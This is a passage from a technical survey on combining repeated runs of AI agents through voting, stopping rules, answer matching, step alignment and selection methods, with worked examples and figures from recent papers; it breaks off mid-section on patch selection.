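Some of those runs cannot change the result. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the leader and the runner-up after $t$ of at most $N$ runs. The leader is certain to win once

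$$v_1 > v_2 + (N - t)$$

because even if every remaining vote went to the runner-up, it would still fall short. EMS uses this rule. It first calls the models that most often agreed with the final vote on similar questions in the past. Liu and colleagues found that it needed 5.8 of the nine models on average and used 44% fewer tokens, with the same 87.0% accuracy. Calling the models in random order already reduced the average to 6.3, so most of the saving in calls came from the stopping rule. They also report seven GPQA questions on which stopping early gave a wrong answer that the full vote corrected. This is impossible if both methods counted the same votes, and the paper does not explain it.

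An operator can stop sooner by accepting some risk that the leader would have changed. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed a rule called Adaptive-Consistency. It considers only the top two answers, treats every possible split between them as equally likely at the start, and computes the probability that the current leader is really the more common one:

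$$P = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}$$

Sampling stops when $P$ exceeds 0.95. On mathematics problems, the rule used 13.8 samples on average instead of 40, and accuracy went from 73.2% to 73.1%. The saving depends on how consistent the model is. Across all tasks, with a limit of 40 samples, GPT-3.5 used an average of 10.0 and Vicuna-13B used 21.7.

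The 0.95 threshold does not guarantee a 5% error rate, because the program checks after every vote and can stop when one answer leads by chance. If two answers are equally likely, the first four votes still agree one time in eight, and the rule then stops with $P = 0.97$.

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives a stopping rule that controls the error rate however often the operator checks. The rule tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one euro and bets that each new vote will go to the current leader. If the leader isn't truly ahead, the bets are fair at best, and a gambler in a fair game has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten euros. An operator who tolerates an error rate $\varepsilon$ therefore sets a target of $1/\varepsilon$ euros. The rule makes two series of bets, one against the runner-up and one against all the remaining answers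 combined, and the operator stops when both have reached the target.

The table shows the runs for one dispute, with a limit of ten. The third run returns 95 euros and all the others return 120. The last column gives the smaller of the gambler's two sums, calculated with a uniform prior. The first vote is used only to identify the leader.

| Run | Answer | Votes for 120 and 95 | Most that 95 can still reach | Adaptive-Consistency | Gambler's money |
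|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1, 0 | 9 | 0.750 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 120 | 2, 0 | 8 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 95 | 2, 1 | 8 | 0.688 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 120 | 3, 1 | 7 | 0.813 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 120 | 4, 1 | 6 | 0.891 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 120 | 5, 1 | 5 | 0.938 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 120 | 6, 1 | 4 | 0.965 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 120 | 7, 1 | 3 | 0.980 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 120 | 8, 1 | 2 | 0.989 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 120 | 9, 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 11.3 |

95 could still tie for the lead after six runs but not after seven, by which point Adaptive-Consistency has also passed its threshold. The gambler reaches ten euros only on the last run. If every run had returned 120, Adaptive-Consistency would have stopped after four runs and the other two rules after six.

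The certificate therefore saves little when the limit is small. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 9.7 of ten samples on average at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 74.9 of 100. The larger limit was hardly worth having, since a vote over all 100 samples was right 62.2% of the time and a vote over ten 61.6%. Close contests are expensive to certify. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number of runs as

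$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the top two answers. A lead of 60% to 30% needs about 46 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the rule reaches its limit without a certificate, it returns the leader and marks the result as an abstention, which an operator can use as a reason to escalate.

### What a certificate covers

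These methods certify which answer the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong. In Chen and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, GPT-3.5 preferred a wrong verdict on the hard claim by 56% to 34%, and about 86 votes would certify that verdict by the formula above. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026), which develops a certificate for tasks whose possible answers are unknown in advance, describes its guarantee as distinct from correctness.

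The proof also needs independent runs, so shared state invalidates the certificate. If the runs branch late, the certificate covers only answers that follow from their shared opening. Changes of leader are another problem, because the gambler keeps money won by betting on an earlier leader, while the proof assumes that no leader along the way was truly ahead. Ota and colleagues, and Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, avoid this by choosing the candidate answer before collecting the votes that test it.

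A certificate for one task is also weak evidence about the next. When Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems, its favoured answer got about 42% of the samples on average. Their rule, which requires an answer to have more than half of the probability, still issued certificates on 24% of the problems. Those certificates may all have been valid for their own problems, but they were not evidence that the model usually has a majority answer.

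An operator who uses the agreement score should stop sampling when the decision to accept or escalate is settled, which can happen after the winner is known. Three matching votes decide a five-run vote, but the final score could still be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the program can accept at the fourth matching vote and escalate as soon as no answer can reach four. The earlier dispute that produced 120, 120, 95, 130 and 88 would go to the accountant after four runs. If the operator requires all the runs to agree, the program can escalate at the first disagreement.

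### Cost and waiting time

Requiring agreement raises the cost of each accepted task because every task needs more runs and fewer tasks pass. If each run costs $c$, every task gets $k$ runs, and a share $q$ of tasks pass, each accepted task costs $kc/q$. Mehta puts the cost of three runs on a HotpotQA question at \$0.03 to \$0.15, depending on the model, or \$0.01 to \$0.05 per run. The table applies this range to GPT-5's results when all runs must agree. The waiting times are illustrative and assume that a run takes one minute four times out of five and three minutes otherwise, whether or not its answer agrees with the others.

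| Runs | Tasks accepted | Accepted answers correct | Runs per accepted task | Cost per accepted task | Average wait, all at once | Average wait, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 79.6% | 1 | \$0.01–0.05 | 1.4 min | 1.4 min |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88.1% | 5.4 | \$0.05–0.27 | 2.0 min | 4.2 min |
| 5 | 48.1% | 90.2% | 10.4 | \$0.10–0.52 | 2.3 min | 7.0 min |
| 10 | at most 48.1% | – | at least 20.8 | at least \$0.21–1.04 | 2.8 min | 14.0 min |

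The limits for ten runs follow from the results for five, because ten runs can all agree only if every group of five among them does. Going from three runs to five nearly doubles the cost of an accepted task and raises the accuracy of accepted answers by about two percentage points. These figures leave out the cost of handling escalated tasks, which can be far larger. If a person charges \$5 to handle one, escalating 45% of tasks adds about \$2.24 to the average cost per incoming task.

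Starting all the runs at once keeps the wait short but gives up most of the savings from early stopping. EMS compromises by starting with the smallest number of runs that could decide the vote, five out of nine, and adding more one at a time. On a set of algebra problems, calling all nine models at once took an average of 26.3 seconds, while EMS took 14.2 because it did not always have to wait for the slowest model. An operator using five runs of one agent could likewise start with three, or with four if accepting an output requires four matching votes.

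## Making runs comparable: matching answers and aligning steps

Votes, agreement scores and stopping rules depend on a program that decides whether two runs gave the same answer. Suppose five runs of the invoice agent return "120", "€120.00", "120 EUR", "EUR 120" and "95". A program that compares the raw text finds five different answers and an agreement score of 0.2. A program that reads each output as an amount in euros finds four votes for 120 and a score of 0.8.

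### Matching final answers

Normalisation means rewriting every output in a standard form before comparing it. Typical rules convert text to lower case, remove extra spaces, and put dates, numbers and currencies into one format. Two outputs then count as an exact match if their normalised forms are identical. Simple rules miss some variants. For example, lower-casing would not have merged "steven king" with "Stephen King" in the earlier question about *Intensity*, because the spelling differs too.

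Matching rules that are too strict can change the winner as well as lower the score. Suppose that 60% of runs find the right answer but write it in two equally common forms, while 40% find the same wrong answer and always write it the same way. The program then counts 30%, 30% and 40%, and with enough runs the wrong answer wins. Rules that are too loose can also change the winner, by merging different answers. If 40% of runs find the right answer and two different wrong answers have 30% each, a rule that merges the wrong answers gives them a combined 60%, and they win. Deleting all punctuation, for example, makes 1.20 match 120, and dropping minus signs makes a credit match a charge of the same amount.

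A program can group free-text outputs by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The program then groups texts whose vectors are close. This is risky when one word matters, since "the customer is owed 120 euros" and "the customer is not owed 120 euros" may have close vectors despite their opposite meanings. The program can also use a language model to check whether two texts imply each other.

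Any rule that matches answers by closeness can also produce chains. With a tolerance of five euros, 112 matches 116 and 116 matches 120, but 112 does not match 120. If an answer can join a group by matching any one member, all three end up together. If it has to match every member, 116 can be grouped with either 112 or 120, and the order in which the program reads the runs may decide the vote.

### Matching code and records

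Code allows stricter comparisons. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reviews 178 leaderboard entries and describes several ways of matching patches. The repair system Agentless removes superficial differences from the text of each patch and returns the most frequent version. Another system, TRAE, compares syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program fit together, such as which condition controls which statement, and leave out spacing. Two patches that differ only in layout have the same tree, but renaming a variable usually produces a different one, even though the program does the same thing.

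Patches with identical syntax trees can still have different test results. *Decided or Open?* (2026) groups archived Java patches by a fingerprint of their syntax trees, with comments removed. In some groups, the archive listed one copy as passing its tests and another as failing to compile. The paper treats the result for the whole group as unknown, because retesting one copy could not settle the conflict.

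A program that merges matching patches before a vote must record how many runs produced each one. Otherwise, a patch from four runs and a patch from one run would each get one vote. *InfCode-C++* (2025) describes a repair system that removes differences in formatting and comments, keeps only patches that behave differently from one another, and has a language model score them on fit with the bug report, small size and consistency with the suspected location of the bug. The scoring ignores how many runs produced each patch, which may work when a model is the judge but would make a vote meaningless.

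The most direct comparison is to run the patches on the same tests and group those that behave alike. Martinez and Franch describe a system that groups patches by which bug-reproducing tests they pass. This merges correct patches that take different approaches, but it can also merge patches with different errors. A single pass-or-fail test allows only two groups, so at least three of any five patches must fall in the same group, and the agreement score cannot drop below 0.6. Comparing the patches' actual outputs separates more of the wrong ones, and using more varied tests separates even more.

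Records need a rule for each field. The table shows the entries that three runs of the invoice agent would make for one dispute.

| Field | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | C-1041 | c-1041 | C-1041 | ignore case |
| Amount | 120.00 | 120 | 120.00 | compare as numbers |
| Currency | EUR | EUR | USD | exact match |
| Invoice lines | 3, 7 | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | ignore order |
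| Reason | late delivery | goods arrived late | late delivery | compare meaning |
| Created at | 10:02 | 10:05 | 10:09 | skip |

If every character has to match, all three records differ and the score is 0.33. With the rules in the table, runs 1 and 2 agree and the score is 0.67. If the program didn't compare currencies, the score would be 1 and run 3's mistake would go undetected. The comparison should include any field where a difference would change what happens to the customer.

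### Testing the matching rule

To test a matching rule, an operator needs pairs of outputs that a person has judged to be the same or different. The pairs judged the same show how often the rule creates false disagreement, and the pairs judged different show how often it creates false agreement. About 50 pairs of each kind is a reasonable start, although a rule that makes no mistakes on 50 pairs could still have an error rate of nearly 6%.

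*Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar, 2026) shows why both sets matter. It compares an agent's work on a software project with its work on a rewritten version that behaved the same. On the project pylint, the agent's two outputs were 0.175 apart, but the rewriting alone, with no agent involved, produced a distance of 0.176. The first distance was therefore not evidence that the rewriting had affected the agent. Translating the second output back into the terms of the original project reduced the distance to 0.019.

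The same experiments also produced false agreement. One translation rule, tuned only on harmless examples, removed wrapper code (code placed around an existing function). It erased all eight known failures in each of two test sets, one of them held out. Another rule, which inserted the helper code where the program called it, preserved every failure. Testing only on outputs that should match would not have revealed this difference between the rules.

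### Aligning the steps of two runs

Comparing steps shows where two runs diverged, which helps a reviewer who has to decide between them. Consider three runs:

- A: search, open, extract, compute, answer
- B: search, search, open, extract, answer
- C: search, open, compute, answer

Matching by position compares A's first step with B's first, A's second with B's second, and so on. A and B then match on only two of five steps, "search" at the start and "answer" at the end, because B's extra search pushes everything after it back by one place.

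The longest common prefix is the sequence of steps two runs share before their first difference, which is one step long for A and B. The longest common subsequence is the longest sequence of steps that appears in both runs in the same order, with other steps allowed in between. For A and B, it is search, open, extract, answer, so alignment finds four matching steps, compared with two when matching by position.

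A technique called dynamic programming finds the longest common subsequence by solving the problem for short openings of the two runs and extending them. Let $a_i$ be step $i$ of the first run, $b_j$ step $j$ of the second, and $L(i,j)$ the answer for the first $i$ steps of one and the first $j$ of the other. $L$ is zero when either opening is empty, and otherwise

$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if } a_i = b_j \\ \max\{L(i-1,\,j),\; L(i,\,j-1)\} & \text{if } a_i \neq b_j \end{cases}$$

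If the latest steps match, the program adds one to the best result without them. If they don't match, at least one of them must be left out, and the program keeps the better option. For A (down the side) and B (across the top), this gives:

| | – | search | search | open | extract | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| search | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
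| extract | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| compute | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The result is in the bottom right corner, and the program recovers the alignment by tracing back the choices that led there. Aligning two runs of 50 steps each takes only 2,500 comparisons.

Edit distance counts differences instead of matches. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one run into the other:

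$$D(i,j) = \min\{D(i-1,\,j)+1,\;\; D(i,\,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,\,j-1)+\mathbf{1}(a_i \neq b_j)\}$$

with $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. Turning A into B takes two edits, inserting a search and deleting "compute".

| Pair | Same position | Common prefix | Common subsequence | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

To compare runs of different lengths, researchers divide the number of matches by a length, and the score depends on which length they choose. Dividing by the length of the shorter run gives A and C a perfect 1, even though A has an extra step, while dividing by the longer gives 0.8. Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar found a similar flaw in Earth-Agent, a benchmark that divides the length of the common prefix by the length of a reference run. An agent could complete the reference steps, add any number of unnecessary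 ones, and still get a perfect score. This happened in 218 of 1,532 cases. Dividing by the longer length fixed the flaw and changed which configuration ranked first.

### When matching steps mean the same thing

These methods compare labels, so someone has to decide how specific to make them. If the label is only "search", steps with unrelated queries match, but if it includes the full query, steps whose queries differ by one word do not.

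Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Successes Make Good References?*, argue for comparing an agent's actions instead of the responses from its tools. Responses are long, and two that contain the same record can differ in field order. Identical responses can also come from different states, for example when two rooms in a simulated house have the same description but an earlier action has moved an object. If two runs start from the same state and the tools respond predictably, identical actions must lead to identical states. This guarantee covers the common prefix, but it covers later matches only if the unmatched steps in between leave both runs in the same state. B's extra search meets this condition. An extra step that changed the contract record would not, and the matching "open" actions would then return different contents.

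Li and colleagues used alignment to choose training material. When a small student model failed a task, they showed its teacher the successful run most similar to the failed one. On unseen household tasks in the simulator ALFWorld, a student based on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 85.8% of the time when they chose the example run by longest common subsequence. The rate was 74.6% with common prefix, 70.1% with edit distance and 78.4% with no example run. These results support allowing for detours when aligning runs, though they concern training, not voting. Runs can also differ and still succeed. Among airline customer-service tasks that the teacher solved at least once in four runs, 82.8% had at least two different successful runs.

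### How far alignment can be trusted

In real runs, position matching fails for the same reason as in the example. In *Beyond Timestamps*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct four times on each of 100 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and compared all 600 pairs of runs of the same task. Among turns with the same number where both runs were still going and both actions were readable, 58.9% had different types of action, such as a search in one run and a product selection in the other. This figure does not measure how often the runs made different decisions overall, or how often they were wrong.

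Chen and colleagues also looked for the same action on the same product anywhere in the two runs, keeping the matches in order. In 79.7% of these matches the turn numbers differed, by a median of four turns. But there were only 143 matches, covering 1.7% of the actions, so they are weak evidence about typical steps. The model was also weak, completing just 0.8% of WebShop tasks exactly without further training, and a better agent might take fewer aimless steps.

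Matching steps by the meaning of the model's reasoning may not help much. During training, Chen and colleagues compared the model's reasoning with that of a copy that had extra hints. The average similarity was 0.760 when both were in the same state and 0.721 for any two steps from different runs of the same task, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 in both cases. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a same-state pair scores higher than a different-run pair only about 61% of the time. Some of the different-run pairs were probably in similar situations too, which would narrow the gap. Their matching rule therefore requires similar actions as well as similar reasoning.

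A second problem is that several alignments can be equally good. A's single search can match either of B's two searches, so the extra search could be B's first step or its second. Both alignments have four matches, so there is no basis for choosing between them. If one run reads ten files and another reads nine, and every step is labelled "read", the missing step could be any of the ten.

Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar measured how much the choice of alignment matters in 1,699 published pairs of runs on coding and database tasks. One run in each pair worked on the original task and the other on a slightly altered version. An earlier study had treated late differences as a worse sign than early ones. The actions differed in 1,586 pairs. In 47.5% of those, some optimal alignments placed the differences, on average, in the first 40% of the run while others placed them in the second half, so the data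 cannot show whether the runs differed early or late. An even larger share had more than one optimal alignment, since two standard ways of breaking ties gave different answers in 55.9% of pairs.

The ambiguity was worst when agents repeated one kind of action. For the coding agent Codex, the possible average positions spanned 47% of the run, compared with 9% for OpenHands, whose actions were more varied. Adding file names or arguments to the labels should therefore reduce the ambiguity. Matching steps without regard to order is even less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues compared a run with itself this way, they found 32 equally good matchings, and the score for consistent order could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the matching chosen.

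None of this affects the edit distance, which is the same for every optimal alignment. It also doesn't affect the first step at which two runs differ, which some researchers use as a sign of failure. An operator can rely on both, but should report a range for any other claim about where the runs diverged.

### Voting in columns or choosing a typical run

Once several runs are aligned, it is tempting to take a vote on each step. One alignment of the three runs gives six columns, where a dash means that the run skipped the step:

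| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | search | open | extract | compute | answer |
| B | search | search | open | extract | – | answer |
| C | – | search | open | – | compute | answer |
| Vote | – | search | open | extract | compute | answer |

Here the vote returns A. Suppose A were replaced by a run D that already has the right document and goes straight to the open, extract, compute and answer steps. The vote in every column would stay the same, but none of the three runs would have executed the winning sequence. That sequence would have no tool responses or final answer, so the operator would have to run the agent again to get them.

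The combined sequence can also be harmful. Suppose the agent decides in all three runs to repay 120 euros as two credits of 60, but books them on different invoice lines. The first run uses lines 1 and 2, the second lines 2 and 3, and the third lines 1 and 3. Each credit has two votes out of three, so the column vote issues all three credits and pays 180 euros instead of the 120 chosen in every run. Any two steps that each have a majority must appear together in at least one run, because two majorities always overlap, but with three such steps there may be no run that contains all three.

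Combining parts works better when a program can check the result. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a web framework, for which six agents each submitted a patch that failed. The fix needed changes in two places. Each change appeared in three of the patches, but no patch contained a complete fix. The paper's program, PatchFusion, combined the two changes and dropped unsupported additions, and the result passed the official tests. On eight SWE-bench tasks, PatchFusion built a patch that no agent had submitted. Such a patch can be correct even when every run is wrong, so this method can exceed oracle accuracy. But a patch is fixed text that can be tested afterwards, while the later steps of a run depend on what the tools returned earlier.

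The alternative is to keep a whole run and choose the one most similar to the others, known as the medoid. If $s(i,j)$ is the similarity of runs $i$ and $j$, the program picks the run with the largest $\sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j)$. When similarity is measured by common subsequences, A scores $4+4=8$ and B and C score 7 each, so A wins. When it is measured by edit distance, A and C tie with a total of 3. Among B, C and D, C has the smallest total edit distance, with 4 compared with 5 for each of the others. C may still be wrong, but an agent actually produced that run, and its answer follows from its own steps.

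### Trees and graphs for many runs

Pairwise comparisons become hard to read with dozens of runs. A prefix tree merges the runs into one structure, where they share a branch until their steps differ. A, B and C share the first search. B then branches off, while A and C share the "open" step before separating.

*SEAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built such trees from 3,168 coding runs on 186 tasks to find the decisions that mattered most. Each step's score is the share of runs passing through it that succeeded. If the scores of two alternative steps after the same opening differ by more than 0.5, the pair is marked as critical and used to train a model. This method found 983 critical pairs, but some are probably noise, because branches soon contain very few runs. Overall, 21% of the runs succeeded. If two equally good steps are each followed by one run with that chance of success,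 one run will succeed and the other fail about a third of the time, and the pair will be marked as critical.

*SEAlign* discards runs that barely overlap with the others, which makes sense for training data. An operator who borrows the method to score agreement should leave out this filter, because those runs are evidence of disagreement, and removing them would make the agent look more certain than it is.

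A prefix tree also never lets runs rejoin. B's "open" and "extract" sit on a separate branch from A's, just because of the extra search, and the tree needs 11 nodes for only 14 steps. A graph can merge similar steps wherever they occur. Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGraph*, describe each step by a set of features, including the tool, the type of command, the file and the kind of response. The similarity of steps $i$ and $j$, with feature sets $K_i$ and $K_j$, is

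$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_{f \in K_i \cap K_j} w_f}{\sum_{f \in K_i \cup K_j} w_f}$$

where the weight $w_f$ is larger for rarer features. Two steps that hit the same unusual error in the same file are therefore more similar than two that both read some file. The program links steps that are among each other's nearest neighbours and divides the graph into tightly connected blocks. (*TRACE* makes a different kind of link, through documents that several runs have used.)

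Nian and colleagues applied this to runs by five models on 427 tasks and asked two people to judge whether the steps in 400 pairs were similar. Excluding unclear cases, the annotators judged 84.8% of pairs within a block similar, but also 40.2% of pairs from different blocks. The blocks give a useful rough overview of a run, but they would be a poor basis for counting votes because they separate many steps that people consider alike. They also matched human judgment better on some tasks than others. The gap between the two percentages was 89 points on SWE-bench but only 25 on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

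The map can still help a run in progress. Nian and colleagues marked blocks where earlier runs had tended to fail. When a new SWE-bench run reached a similar state, they continued it with either a short diagnostic note or a higher temperature. The better of the two changes raised the share of solved issues from 40.4% to 43.5%, although which one helped depended on the model provider. Annotators judged 36% of the marked blocks to be ordinary exploration, so reaching one is a weak reason to stop a run.

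## Choosing one completed run by vote

Once a program can identify matching outputs, it can pick the winning answer by plurality vote. It must then choose one of the runs that gave that answer, because their explanations and record entries may differ. It can choose one at random or use the medoid of those runs.

### Ties and answers that never repeat

If five runs return 120, 120, 95, 95 and 130, the vote is tied between 120 and 95. Choosing between them at random is fair but doesn't improve accuracy, which is why a vote over two runs is no more accurate than a single run. A sixth run breaks the tie only if it returns 120 or 95. The operator should avoid tie rules that depend on the answer itself, because a rule such as always taking the smaller amount would repeatedly underpay customers.

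In *TRACE*, a vote over two runs on long web-search tasks was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 59.7% for a single run, which seems to contradict this rule. This is probably because the program dropped runs that ended without an answer, while the single-run figure counted them as wrong. In one set of runs by gpt-oss-120B, only 9,509 of 13,280 had an answer to count. Dropping empty runs before a vote is sensible, but they should stay in the denominator of the agreement score. Otherwise, three matching answers and two failures would score 1 instead of 0.6.

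Sometimes no answer repeats. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents that share notes while they work. Asked for the founding year of a 19th-century shop in Shanghai, three agents answered 1885, 1848 and 1853. Each answer had one vote, though 1853 was correct. The operator should first check whether the matching rule has treated equivalent answers as different. If the answers do differ, the vote counts don't show which is best, so the selector needs other evidence or the task should be escalated.

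### Weighting votes by confidence

One source of other evidence is the model's own confidence. If run $i$ returns answer $a_i$ and reports confidence $c_i$, a confidence-weighted vote returns

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

A simpler rule, often called best-of-N, returns the answer from the run with the highest confidence. Suppose three runs return 120 with confidence 0.5 each, two return 95 with 0.8 each, and one returns 130 with 0.9. The plurality vote picks 120, the weighted vote picks 95 because its total confidence is 1.6 against 1.5 for 120, and best-of-N picks 130.

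Adding up confidences is a rough method even when they are accurate. The best weight for a run with confidence $c$ is $\ln[c/(1-c)]$ if there are two possible answers, the runs' errors are independent, and each confidence equals the true probability that the run is right. One run at 0.9 then outweighs two at 0.6 that disagree with it, by 2.20 to 0.81, whereas adding the confidences would select the pair's answer, by 1.2 to 0.9. Reported confidences are rarely that accurate, so an operator should test any weighting on the pilot runs.

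*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen et al., 2026) compared these rules using eight runs per question. The table averages the results on three short-answer benchmarks: BrowseComp (hard web-search questions), BrowseComp-Plus (questions searched over a fixed collection of documents), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The last column gives results for a rule that returns the run with the fewest tool calls.

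| Model | Single run | Plurality | Confidence-weighted | Most confident run | Fewest tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33.8% | 39.5% | 49.0% | 50.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.1% | 52.6% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 56.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53.4% | 61.0% | 66.5% | 68.2% | 62.8% |

Plurality voting added six to eight points here, whereas Mehta found a gain of at most two points with three runs. Using confidence added a good deal more. But the benefit depends heavily on the model and the task. In the *TRACE* experiments, weighting by confidence raised average accuracy on long search tasks only from 75.5% to 76.7%, and it made no difference for the model OpenResearcher on two of the three benchmarks. For long medical answers from MiniMax-M2.5, Lee and colleagues found that the most confident run scored 8.8, slightly below the 9.7 of the average run.

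An agent can also be confident in an answer that its own notes contradict. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an agent had to identify a building that met eight conditions. It submitted a wrong answer with 65% confidence, even though its notes recorded that the building failed at least two of the conditions.

Choosing the run with the fewest tool calls is based on the idea that an agent searches less when it finds the answer. But a run may also be short because the agent gave up early. In the *TRACE* experiments with OpenResearcher's runs on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, this rule scored 51.5%, below the 55.4% of a single run.

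Hu and colleagues compared the same selectors on BrowseComp, using teams of two agents. They varied how much text an agent could accumulate before summarising it for the other. The agents read each other's notes, so their answers are not independent votes.

| Text before summary (tokens) | At least one right | Plurality | Confidence-weighted | Most confident | Fewest tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
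| 16,000 | 49.5% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 45.0% |
| 32,000 | 60.0% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| 64,000 | 52.0% | 42.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 44.5% |
| 96,000 | 47.0% | 41.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 38.0% |
| 128,000 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 36.5% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

These figures are poor evidence for choosing a selector. Hu and colleagues say they break ties by confidence. With two agents, every disagreement is a tie, so plurality, the weighted vote and the most confident agent should nearly always give the same answer. Yet their scores differ by up to eight points in the 64,000 row, and the paper does not explain why. In the 96,000 row, the most confident agent's score exceeds the share of questions that at least one agent got right, which is impossible if both figures come from the same runs. In larger teams, of up to eight copies of one model or four different models, every selector improved with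 more agents. The selectors came closer to the oracle when the models differed.

Another kind of confidence comes from token probabilities. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) used it in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* for tasks such as writing shell commands, where correct outputs often differ and so few votes match exactly. Their method scores each output by the product, mean or minimum of its token probabilities and returns the highest-scoring one. When outputs differ in length, the choice of formula can change which one is returned. Ten tokens at 0.95 have a product of 0.60 and a hundred tokens at 0.99 have a product of 0.37, so the product gives the short output the higher score, while the mean gives it to the long one. The method also requires token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

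### Voting on fields, lists and rankings

When an output has several parts, a program can vote on each part separately. This lets it use runs that are only partly right. If a record has ten fields and every run gets a different one wrong, no two whole records match, but each field may still have a clear majority.

Voting on each field separately can combine values that do not belong together. Suppose the invoice agent returns 108 dollars twice, and 100 euros, 95 euros and 90 euros once each. The most common amount is 108 and the most common currency is the euro, so separate votes produce 108 euros, which no run returned. Fields that depend on each other, such as an amount and its currency, need a joint vote. The program can then look for a complete run that contains all the winning values and escalate if there is none.

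For an unordered list, the natural rule is to include every item that appears in more than half of the runs. This kind of vote would have been possible on DeepSearchQA, a benchmark whose questions have several correct items, although Lee and colleagues treated voting there as impossible. Suppose that a question has five correct items, and each run finds each item 80% of the time, independently, and adds no wrong ones. Voting on each item over five runs raises the chance of returning the complete list from 33% for a single run to 74%. If missing an item is worse than including a wrong one, the operator can lower the threshold below half.

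When runs return rankings, the voting rule needs to take lower positions into account. Suppose five runs rank three possible causes of a billing error. Two runs rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. Counting only first places leaves A and C tied with two votes each. The Borda count gives an item two points for first place, one for second and none for third, so B wins with six points, against five for A and four for C. Three of the five runs also rank B above A, and three rank B above C. The Borda count suits a reviewer who will read down the list. If the agent acts only on the first item, a vote on first places is a better fit.

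### Asking a model to choose

Counting votes fails when outputs are long and no simple rule can match them. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the outputs into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. This extends voting to summaries and other free text. The prompt grows with the number of outputs, and the model's choice may depend on their order. The method also doesn't count how many outputs agree, so the operator has to calculate an agreement score separately.

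*Latent Self-Consistency* (2025) avoids the long prompt. It trains a few special tokens that are added to each output to turn it into a vector, then selects the output whose vector is most similar to the others. This is close to choosing a medoid with a learned measure of similarity. Both methods select for agreement, so they will favour a mistake that most outputs share.

A model can also judge which output is right. Li and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in their study of general agents. One compared two runs at a time, kept the one the model preferred and compared it with the next, until one was left. Selecting from $k$ runs takes $k-1$ comparisons, and a correct run that enters early has to win nearly all of them. Suppose the judge prefers a correct run to a wrong one 80% of the time and only one run is correct. If the order is random, the correct run wins 62% of the time among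 four runs but only 42% among eight. Extra runs usually include some correct ones, which this calculation leaves out, but it shows how a selector can get worse as the set grows.

The score for their other method counts only the correct runs that the model recognised, so a judge that approved everything would have got full marks. Li and colleagues also report that GPT-5, as an outside judge, generally did worse than the models did at judging their own runs, and they suggest that models understand their own reasoning better. But if they scored GPT-5 in the same way, its lower score may only mean that it was stricter. Even with one run, where there is nothing to select, GPT-5 scored below the run's actual success rate because it rejected some correct work.

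The main text defines the winner of their majority vote as the answer with the most agreement, but does not state when two code patches agree. If the count used the benchmark's pass-or-fail results, the vote would rely on information a deployed selector does not have, so its coding score would not indicate what an operator could achieve.

### Choosing among patches

In 2025, the coding tools company Augment entered an agent on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write several patches for each issue and OpenAI's o1 as the selector. o1 read the issue and the patches, then picked the patch that best represented the majority.

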